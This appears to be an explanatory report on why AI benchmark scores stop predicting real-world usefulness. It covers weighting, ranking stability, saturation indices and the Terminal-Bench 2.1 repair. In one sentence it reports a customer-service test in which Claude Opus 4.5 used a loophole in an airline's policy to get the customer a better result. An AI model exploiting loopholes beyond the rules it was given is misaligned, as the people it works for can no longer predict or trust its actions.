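# Benchmark obsolescence and shifting task definitions: when AI test scores stop predicting real-world performance

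## What a benchmark score is and how it can part from real use

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. People use benchmarks to compare AI models, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and customers look at them when choosing one. Governments also use them, according to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026).

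Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace benchmarking to the 1960s, when computer buyers ran the same program on several machines to decide which to purchase. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted a similar arrangement, funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Teams competed using public training data, and a referee scored their entries. Both kinds of test closely resembled a job that somebody wanted done. A current model may draft a letter, fix a program and explain a tax rule within the same hour, so how closely a test resembles the job is now a separate question.

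### From items to a score

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item, and each item needs a grader to decide whether an answer counts as correct. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, distinguishes between program, model and human graders. A program that looks for an exact string costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it rejects a right answer in an unexpected form. A model can grade free text, but someone has to check its verdicts against human ones. Human experts remain the standard but are slow and expensive. Many items also come with a known correct answer, called a reference solution, which proves that the item is solvable and lets the designers test the grader.

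*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, to show how these parts fit together. The benchmark is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the grader checks whether it exactly matches the stored answer. Counting the matches is mechanical, but concluding from many matches that the model can reason mathematically is an inference, and most disputes about benchmarks are about that inference.

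Even the score on a single item depends on how testers calculate it. Models give different answers on different runs, so testers often let a model try an item several times. If it succeeds on 75 percent of attempts, its average score is 0.75, its chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 98 percent, and its chance of three successes in a row is about 42 percent. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts may care about getting at least one success, while a company that puts the model in front of customers probably cares about getting three in a row.

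Some benchmarks test agents, which are models that have tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and act over many steps. The software that supplies the tools and runs the model is called the harness, and Anthropic stresses that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and harness together. Testers also limit time, memory and computing power. An agent that needs two hours for a job will fail it under a one-hour limit, and a machine with too little memory can produce a whole run of failures unrelated to the model's ability. The score therefore applies to a model in a particular harness under particular limits, although headlines usually give only the model's name.

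SWE-bench, an agent benchmark, recurs throughout this report. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of these tests failed before the original repair, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The reference solution, or "gold patch", comes from the pull request (a proposed code change) that the project's maintainers accepted. Many later comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 items that software developers had screened for fairness (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

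### Two sums

The single number that a benchmark yields, its aggregate score, is a weighted sum:

B = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's result on item i, between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is the item's weight. The weights add up to 1 and are usually equal, so on the full SWE-bench each wᵢ is 1/2,294 and B is the share of issues resolved.

Giving every item equal weight is also a choice about what the score emphasizes. If 70 of 100 items are easy, they make up 70 percent of the score. Some benchmarks instead average within each subject first and then across subjects. If one subject has ten items and another has ninety, each item in the smaller subject then counts nine times as much as an item in the larger one.

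Usefulness can take a similar form. At time t it is a sum over the kinds of request r that people actually make:

U(t) = Σ p(r, t) · v(r, t) · q(r)

The term p(r, t) is how often requests of kind r occur at time t, and the frequencies for all kinds make up the use distribution. The term v(r, t) is the value users place on a good answer, and q(r) is the model's success rate by the users' own standard. The sum counts a wrong answer as zero, which seems too lenient for medicine or law, but v can include the harm from wrong answers. If a right answer gains a and a wrong one loses b, these amounts affect the comparison between two models only through a + b, so v can be set to that total.

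The most similar published formula is in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic study of why models do well on one request and badly on a similar one. Gans replaces a benchmark's own weights with weights from usage logs, and adds that the weights should reflect stakes as well as frequency when some errors are far more serious than others.

When designers release a benchmark, they fix every part of B except the model's answers, but everything in U can still change. B can diverge from U in three ways: the benchmark's weights can differ from the use distribution, the value of an answer can change, and the tasks themselves, or what counts as finishing them, can change.

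### When the weights differ from use

Take two imaginary models and three kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds | Share of benchmark | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 90% | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| Code fix | 60% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Letter to draft | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |

On the benchmark, model A scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.76, and model B scores 0.72. Weighted by real use, A falls to 0.61 and B rises to 0.75. A's four-point lead becomes a fourteen-point deficit entirely because letter writing makes up a larger share of real use than of the benchmark.

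The reversal is possible only because each model is better at something. If B had matched or beaten A on all three kinds of request, no common set of weights could have put A ahead. The size of the lead also matters. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how far a mismatch in difficulty between a benchmark and real use can distort the lead. It places every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. The distortion is at most the product of two numbers: the average distance items would have to move along the scale to reproduce the mix of difficulty in real use, and the steepest rate at which the gap between the two models can change with difficulty. If the average distance is 0.1 and the gap changes by at most 0.5 per unit of difficulty, the benchmark can misstate the lead by at most five percentage points, so this mismatch could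 not reverse a six-point lead. The bound covers only difficulty. A poem and a tax return may be equally hard but have nothing else in common, so correcting for a mismatch in kinds of request, like the one in the table, requires weights for each kind.

If a benchmark has no items in some range of difficulty, it gives that range zero weight, and a model can improve a great deal there without raising its score.

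Gans gives a reason to expect benchmark scores to be too high. His argument can be illustrated by a bridge with equal numbers of two-metre and eight-metre spans, where the long spans sag. An inspector who counts each span once finds an average length of five metres. A walker spends 80 percent of the crossing on long spans and so experiences an average of 6.8 metres. Benchmarks that count every subject once resemble the inspector, and they will overstate a model's performance if its weak regions are also the large ones. The argument depends on that condition. In a field where developers have trained hardest on the most common requests, the bias could just as well run the other way.

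The discussion so far assumes that the use distribution doesn't depend on the model. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, drops that assumption, because people who get a good answer tend to come back with a harder question. In Li's example, 100 users ask each of two models for a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90 percent of the time, but the stronger model's drafts are mostly excellent and the weaker model's mostly generic. Users who receive an excellent draft next make a difficult request, while those who receive a generic one make another routine request. In the second round, the weaker model therefore faces 80 routine and 10 difficult requests and succeeds on 83 percent of them, while the stronger model faces 10 routine and 80 difficult ones and succeeds on 72 percent. The stronger model has the lower overall success rate even though it is at least as good on each kind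 of request. The rule that a model which is nowhere worse cannot score lower overall no longer holds, because each model now faces a different mix of requests.

This makes it harder to treat live use as the standard for checking a benchmark. Li distinguishes comparing models on the same requests from comparing each model on the requests it attracts. In the email example, the first comparison is surely the better guide to which model to deploy, because the weaker model wins the live comparison by discouraging people from asking for more.

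### When the value of an answer changes

Now suppose that real requests match the benchmark's proportions of 60, 20 and 20 percent, but users come to value a good letter three times as much as a solved problem or a code fix. Model A's total is 0.54 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.96 and model B's is 0.42 + 0.14 + 0.48 = 1.04. The order reverses again, even though the mix of requests is the same as the benchmark's.

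A model's value differs between users as well as over time. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) compares what a leaderboard (a public ranking by score) measures with utility, the economist's term for the benefit a consumer gets from a good. Users have to pay to run a model and wait for its answer, but most leaderboards leave out both. One user may reasonably prefer a large model with 95 percent accuracy and another a smaller, cheaper one with 90 percent. No single ranking can suit both, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards publish cost, size and speed and let each user set the weights. This works well for users who know what they want, but it helps less when wants change after a benchmark's release, because someone then has to notice the change and measure it.

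### When the task or the meaning of "done" changes

Reweighting the benchmark's items cannot fix the third kind of divergence. The benchmark's sum covers items that existed when it was released, while the sum for usefulness covers whatever people ask for now. If users begin to delegate tasks that take a whole afternoon and every benchmark item is a five-minute exercise, B has no terms for those longer tasks.

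The standard of success can also change while the request stays the same. On SWE-bench, an issue counts as resolved when the tests pass. A maintainer may also want readable code and a change that fits the plans for the next version, and then sᵢ and q(r) measure success at different things. Anthropic reports a small case from a customer-service benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in an airline's policy to get the customer a better result, and the grader marked the item as failed.

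Task drift occurs when an item changes after release because something outside it has changed. For example, the correct answer to a question about a company's latest revenue changes every quarter, even though the wording stays the same.

### Contamination, saturation and validity

A score may mislead even when the weights, values and tasks are all sound, because both sums rely on the assumption that success on an item is evidence of success on similar requests. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's items or their answers in a model's training data, breaks that assumption. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the causes of falsely high scores. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out, which raises sᵢ without changing q(r). SWE-bench is exposed to contamination because its issues and their fixes are on public web pages, and OpenAI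 considers it likely that the internet text used to train models includes them.

Another problem is saturation, which Akhtar and colleagues define as the top models' scores being statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. To test whether the scores are distinguishable, they check whether the gap between the best and fifth-best models is larger than chance would produce on a test of that size. When the top models score about the same but well below the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation instead, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

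A saturated benchmark may still be valid. Akhtar and colleagues note that if it measured the right thing, saturation means the task can count as solved. An invalid benchmark can rank models by the wrong quality even when it is far from saturated and its scores are widely spread. For example, an arithmetic test that demands answers in an awkward format could rank models by how well they handle the format rather than how well they do arithmetic. Harder questions will spread out the scores on a saturated test, but they won't fix the arithmetic test if they keep the same format.

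Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of skill at calculating with large, untidy numbers. External validity is the degree to which a result on one test holds on other data or in real use. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues distinguish a task, such as recognising what is in a picture, from the dataset and scoring rule used to test it. Many datasets can represent the same task, and success on one may not carry over to the others. A test can have construct validity but lack external validity. For example, a sound measure of school mathematics may predict little about office work. Raji and colleagues use the terms differently,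 treating construct validity as one part of external validity.

Researchers who accept most of these definitions still disagree about how much to trust a score. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, sets out the view that accuracy figures seldom carry over from one dataset to another but the order of the models often does. Others hold that benchmarks become less useful as models improve and the world changes, but that careful design, correction and timely replacement can keep them informative. A third view is that a finite set of items is evidence only about the particular task it samples, and that anyone who wants to conclude more has to supply separate evidence.

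## The view that model rankings hold even when scores do not

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks people have relied on benchmark scores when they should have relied on rankings. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual complaints, including that benchmarks invite gaming, narrow research, and often produce results that fail to transfer to the real world. But the order of the models carries over to new datasets far better than their accuracy does, so Hardt calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He has also written a book on the subject, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025).

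It is surprising that model rankings hold. Statisticians advise researchers to keep a test set locked away, because a team that checks its score repeatedly can fit its model to the quirks of those items. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years. In Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

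Most of the evidence for this view comes from image recognition in the 2010s, when researchers competed on two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In ImageNet, a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. CIFAR-10 has much smaller pictures and only ten categories, such as frogs, trucks and ships.

### Rebuilding two image tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took uploads from about the same years on Flickr, the source of the original photographs, and paid online workers to pick out the pictures that fitted each category, which gave them 10,000 test images. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the collection behind the original, and two graduate students on the team did the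 labelling. The team then ran a decade's worth of models on the old and new tests.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep-learning boom, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. But the order hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both ImageNet tests. The leading model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, but those two were only 0.4 points apart on the old test and tied to one decimal place on the new one.

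Recht and colleagues found that each point of improvement on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. If tuning to the old test images had caused the drop in scores, later models, which came out of more rounds of tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Chance could not explain the drop either, since the sampling error with 10,000 images is only about one point.

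The remaining explanation was that the new pictures were slightly harder. To test this, the team assembled three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs. One version used the pictures that the largest share of workers had matched to the category, and models scored on average 2.1 points higher on it than on the original test. Another matched the workers' rate of agreement to the original's, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original. The labels were correct in both versions, so changing how researchers chose among correctly labelled photographs moved scores by about 14 points. This is roughly the full range separating the convolutional networks (the standard design of the time) that came after AlexNet.

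The experiment doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting. If tuning had inflated all the scores by the same amount, the results would look just as they do. Anyone relying on the accuracy figures would then overestimate the models, but the ranking would not change.

### A deliberately different dataset

The rebuilt tests kept ImageNet's categories and source of photographs, and the models were still trained on the original ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed all three in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, from a large web crawl. The categories were arbitrary nouns that do not occur in ImageNet, and a program chose the images by comparing their captions with a dictionary definition of each noun. No human checked the labels, so many were wrong. The two datasets differ enough that a neural network could tell which one an image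 came from 97 percent of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine architectures (designs for a neural network, before any training) from scratch on the new data, ranging from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. To avoid biasing the results towards the order they expected, they gave every architecture the same amount of tuning, fixed in advance. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 57 to 85 percent on ImageNet, but the nine ranked in exactly the same order. The best design scored about one and a half times as high as AlexNet on both datasets, and across all nine, gains relative to AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

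This is strong evidence that the same models would have come out on top in the 2010s on a very different benchmark, but weaker evidence about the ranking of models that perform similarly. The nine models were milestones spread over a decade, and when Salaudeen and Hardt trained them repeatedly on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. They also acknowledge earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, in which model rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older image datasets, although the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was still strong.

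The scoring rule also seems to have little effect on model rankings. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that ImageNet rankings are largely the same whether a model gets credit only when its first guess is correct, when any of its first five is, or when it gives any of several labels that fit the picture.

### Why order can survive a fall in accuracy

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose that each model has a single level of skill, s, and each image a single level of difficulty. The chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model's accuracy is

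accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. A harder test has a larger μ, which lowers the number inside the brackets for every model by the same amount. Everyone's accuracy falls and nobody changes places.

Two models with skills of 2 and 1.5 would score 92.1 and 85.6 percent on a test with μ = 0 and σ = 1. On a harder test with μ = 0.5, they would score 85.6 and 76.0 percent. The stronger model loses less, so its lead grows from 6.5 points to 9.6. The rebuilt image tests produced the same pattern.

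Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Its main assumption is that one number can summarize each model's skill. In the previous section's example of mathematics problems, code fixes and letters, each model was better at something, and changing the mix of requests reversed their order. So a ranking should carry over when models differ mainly in one general quality, but may not when they have different strengths. Image classifiers of the 2010s came close to the first case, because researchers had trained them all for the same job on the same pictures.

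### Unequal preparation for the test

Developers train language models on different collections of text, which are huge and mostly undisclosed, and then use one model for almost everything. Rankings have sometimes held anyway, for example when Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, was repaired, but two leaderboards for making code run faster have different models in the lead. Hardt accepts in his essay that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years do not extend to today's large suites of language tests, partly because training prepares some models for a test much better than others.

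A developer might mix many multiple-choice questions into the training data, or choose the training text by checking which version raises benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such practices training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Neither practice is cheating, and both differ from contamination because the model need not have seen any of the test items.

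To see how much this matters, they tested 56 models on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and on MMLU, which has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to report such practices. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, called fine-tuning, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

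Two further experiments support their reading. In the first, the researchers took only older models and fine-tuned one copy of each. The fine-tuned copies gained 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer generation's advantage, and the gain disappeared once both groups had received the same further training. The second experiment changed the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, old and new models did about equally well when the grader checked which answer the model rated the most likely continuation of the text. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick a letter, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Making the reverse change to MMLU reduced their lead to under a point. Much of the newer models' apparent advantage in knowledge therefore came from being better at multiple-choice tests.

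Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers propose a similar remedy for benchmarks, which is to fine-tune all the models on the same task data before testing them.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without preparation, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, so (ignoring ties) they disagreed about roughly one pair of models in four. With equal preparation it was 0.76, or about one pair in eight. Agreement rose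 for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately without preparation, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 with it.

For base models, the ranking after fine-tuning seems to reflect something the models already had, rather than an artificial order created by heavy fine-tuning that makes all models alike. Zhang and colleagues ranked base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, by how well they predicted text from 2025, newer than any of the models, before any fine-tuning. That ranking agreed well with the benchmark results after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). The agreement was much weaker for models with instruction training (τ = 0.51).

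The method has practical limits. All 61 models had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and some companies don't let outsiders easily fine-tune their commercial models, so the models that most people use are the hardest to include. Many newer benchmarks also come without training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same model on different collections of reasoning problems can lead to quite different results. The training data supplied with MMLU is mostly about reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The paper proposes a variant that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) and needs no separate training set.

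A more basic disagreement is about whether preparation should count. Zhang and colleagues say that their method compares models' potential, and that direct testing is still how to judge whether a model is ready to deploy. A company that will adapt a model to its own documents should care about potential. A chatbot user gets the model as it is, and benefits if its developer has trained it thoroughly on the kind of question the user asks. Equal fine-tuning would erase that benefit from the ranking. Removing the effect of preparation brings the ranking closer to what users get only when the preparation suits the test and not the use, as with practice at picking letters.

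Preparation also affects developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models competition for the top of a ranking as a game between developers. It proves that under current benchmarks this game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone, so in this model some developer always has a reason to train a little more for the test. If testers fine-tune every model first, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

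### Combining many tasks into one ranking

Language models can attempt almost any task, so benchmark developers combine many tests into a suite and publish one overall ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats this as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some suites rank models by their average score, while others, including HELM, rank them by how often each model outscores another.

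The second method can give odd results. Suppose that a suite has five tasks and ranks three models as follows.

| Number of tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

When only models A and B are compared, A wins on three tasks and B on two, so A leads. Now add C, which loses to B on all five tasks but to A on only three. Each model now has ten comparisons, two on each task. A wins six, B wins seven and C wins two. B takes first place because it gained five wins from C's addition and A gained only three, although the results between A and B have not changed.

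A better rule for combining rankings would not remove the problem entirely. Zhang and Hardt restate for benchmarks a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century. With three or more tasks and three or more models, any rule that works for every possible set of rankings, and places one model above another whenever it does better on every task, must either let a single task determine the outcome or let the order of two models depend on which other models are included.

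Averaging scores avoids this problem but gives the most influence to the task that spreads the models out most, whether or not that task is the most important. If model A leads model B by 10 points on one task and trails by 6 on another, A is 2 points ahead on average. Replacing half of the first task's answer key with random answers would make both models do equally badly on that half, shrinking A's lead on the task to about 5 points. B would then lead by about half a point on average, even though A is still the better model on the first task.

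Zhang and Hardt looked for such effects in seven suites that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. On HELM, adding models from the bottom 80 percent of the field reordered those in the top 20 percent. In general, the more a suite's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more a harmless change could alter the final ranking. Zhang and Hardt measured the worst case by searching for the most disruptive changes, so rankings should be more stable in everyday use than their figures suggest. Still, suites are built to include varied tasks, and that variety makes their rankings less stable.

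Equal fine-tuning would ease this trade-off because it makes the tasks rank models more similarly. But when tasks give similar rankings, each adds little information to the others, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that fewer benchmarks would then be enough.

Hardt also worries in the essay about who will do the grading. As models overtake human evaluators, testers increasingly ask one model to judge another, and such judges favour models similar to themselves. Statistical corrections exist, but when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would.

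### Order without distance

A buyer can't tell from even a perfectly stable ranking how far apart the models are or whether any of them is good enough. A hospital that wants software to read scans, for example, needs to know the error rate. A model's rank also depends on how often developers release new models. An older model falls ten places if a rival developer releases ten small upgrades that all outrank it, but only one place if the developer releases just the last of them.

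Salaudeen and Hardt claim that models kept both their ranking and about the same gains relative to AlexNet across their two datasets, ImageNet and ImageNot. The match in gains depends on measuring accuracy rather than error. The best architecture cut AlexNet's error rate by about two thirds on ImageNet, from 43 to 15 percent, but by one third on ImageNot, from about 60 to 40 percent. Nothing in the two datasets shows which measure is right.

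In 2026, critics of charts that plot benchmark scores over time made this into a general argument. They said that a score is a count of solved items and does not measure ability in any natural unit. If 20 of the 100 problems in a mathematics benchmark can be solved with the same technique, a model that learns it gains 20 points. If the designers had included only two such problems, the same model would have gained two points. Either benchmark might rank models sensibly, but the size of the gain would depend as much on the designers' choice of problems as on the model. Claims of acceleration are even harder to support, because they compare an earlier gain with a later one and so require a point to mean the same thing at both ends of the scale.

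Combining many benchmarks helps less than one might hope. The research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and links them through an S-shaped curve, much like the model of image difficulty above. The estimated gaps between models depend on the shape of that curve. Recht and colleagues called their own choice of curve somewhat arbitrary, and a different one could change the gaps without changing the order. The results also depend on which tests are included. The index began to rise faster in 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time, and if these separate the new models more sharply than the older tests did, part of the acceleration comes from the change in tests. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains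 the whole acceleration.

Defenders of progress charts reply that better units exist, such as hours, which have a true zero, so two hours are twice as long as one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Other researchers measure effects on users, such as how much faster people finish a job with a model's help.

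But an hour is a unit of working time, and ability may not grow in proportion to it. METR's estimates for two earlier Claude models were 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to minutes, that one upgrade would have added more than all previous progress in AI, which hardly anyone believes. Counted in doublings, the upgrade added about 1.3 to the many that came before. The data are the same either way, so we can't tell from them which scale is right. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers completed tasks from its own code about ten times faster than the outside programmers it had hired.

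These objections count against hours as a general scale of intelligence. They matter much less to a manager who wants to know how long a software task can be before a model becomes likely to fail. For that purpose, "the horizon has doubled" has a clear meaning. Measuring effects on users is even more useful to an employer, because time saved converts directly into money. But these effects are slow to measure, and they have to be measured again for each new model or group of workers.

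## The view that benchmarks age and can be repaired

Even someone who trusts only a benchmark's rankings needs items that separate the models and a grader that marks correct answers as correct. Saturated items can no longer separate the best models, and graders can fail because the task drifts or because models find correct solutions that the designers did not foresee. Some researchers therefore think developers should treat a benchmark like software, expecting faults after release, fixing them, numbering the versions and eventually replacing it.

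If a benchmark has 100 items and 30 of them are set up to mark correct answers wrong, no model can score above 70. The best models bunch together near that limit, even if some would do much better than others on working versions of the 30 items. An outsider might conclude that progress had stalled, or that the test was still hard because nobody had passed 70. Discarding the benchmark would waste 70 sound items that took experts time to write. Fixing the other 30 would show how the best models differ, probably for less than a new test would cost.

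### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn largely from the reports that developers publish with their models. For each benchmark they took s₁ and s₅, the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

S = exp(−R²)

The denominator is the standard error of the gap, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. The saturation index, S, equals 1 when the best and fifth-best models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Akhtar and colleagues count saturation as high when S is at least 0.7, which means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

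In a textbook formula, m would be the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number because the 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and they wanted to stop the largest from dominating. If the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best 88 percent on a test of 10,000 items, then with m = 100, S is 0.82 and saturation is high. With m = 10,000, the gap is four and a half standard errors and S is practically zero. When the researchers tried the full number of items, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks remained similar. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. The formula also doesn't account for how close scores are to the maximum, so five models bunched at 30 percent can produce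 a high S too.

With the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9 or more. High saturation was only slightly more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5 percent of those more than five years old and 42.9 percent of those released in the previous two years, and the difference was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless call age a strong predictor, because age and the number of items had the most consistent effects in a regression on many properties. Part of the effect of the number of items comes from the formula, since adding items shrinks the standard error and lowers S even if no score changes. The sample may also understate ageing, because the researchers excluded benchmarks without reasonably current leaderboards, and people have little reason to keep updating a leaderboard once every new model gets nearly full marks.

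Expert authorship seems to help benchmarks last. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, including ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, still separated the top models after years of use. Hiding the test data made no detectable difference, and neither did asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could have missed even a large benefit from hiding the data. The result is therefore a poor reason to publish test answers, though it does support the researchers' warning against relying on secrecy alone.

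Scores alone can reveal saturation but not faulty items. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room they leave for improvement, and how many developers of capable models report them. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, ranked first, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, ranked 140th. None of these measures involves checking the answer key, and errors in the key hold scores down, so a faulty benchmark can appear to have plenty of room for improvement.

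FrontierMath shows how common errors can be even in a benchmark written by experts. It consists of several hundred unpublished math problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page gives the share of problems with errors as 42 percent.

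### The audit of Terminal-Bench

The most detailed published repair concerns Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks, such as cracking a file's password or installing Windows 3.11, that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each task has its own software environment, a human-written reference solution and a set of tests. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports that the best agents scored below 65 percent when the benchmark came out. Before release, people and language models had reviewed the tasks and looked for ways to cheat on them, but within months more than 50 user reports of faulty tasks were still open. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls such a backlog of defects "maintenance debt".

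The researchers set up a procedure in which AI agents look for defects and people decide what to change. For each task, one agent gathers the evidence: the task's files, records of earlier attempts, and users' reports. An auditor agent then checks whether the instructions are clear, whether the task is solvable, and whether the tests accept valid solutions and reject invalid ones. It labels the main defect, if there is one, and drafts a repair. A verifier agent reruns the reference solution, challenges the label, and checks that the repair removes the cause and not just the symptom. The researchers added the verifier because auditors in pilot runs did not reliably notice tasks that had broken since release. The agents get at most five rounds of repair per task. They can't change the benchmark themselves, and its maintainers review every proposal.

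The maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1 in May 2026. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, had already flagged 11 of the 28 in its own audit. There were three kinds of defects, and some tasks had more than one.

| Defect | Share of the 28 tasks | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions and the tests disagree | 57% (16 tasks) | Accept any solution that satisfies the instructions, or state the missing requirement |
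| Task drift | 43% (12 tasks) | Remove the outside dependency, or fix it at one version |
| The environment is unsuitable, often with too little time or memory | 29% (8 tasks) | Raise the limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests need |

In one task, for example, the agent had to speed up a database query, but the tests also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions did not mention. In another, wrong answers passed because a broken installation left the grader with nothing to compare them against. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53 to 37 percent.

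The maintainers went on to repair 57.1 percent of the tasks that the procedure flagged (its precision), and the procedure had flagged 71.4 percent of the tasks they repaired (its recall). These figures are consistent with 35 flagged tasks, 20 of them among the 28 repaired tasks. Because the procedure helped to produce the list of 28, the figures are not independent evidence of its accuracy. A defect that the agents overlooked and no user reported is missing from the list, so it can't lower the recall. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and recommend using the procedure to sort candidates before human review.

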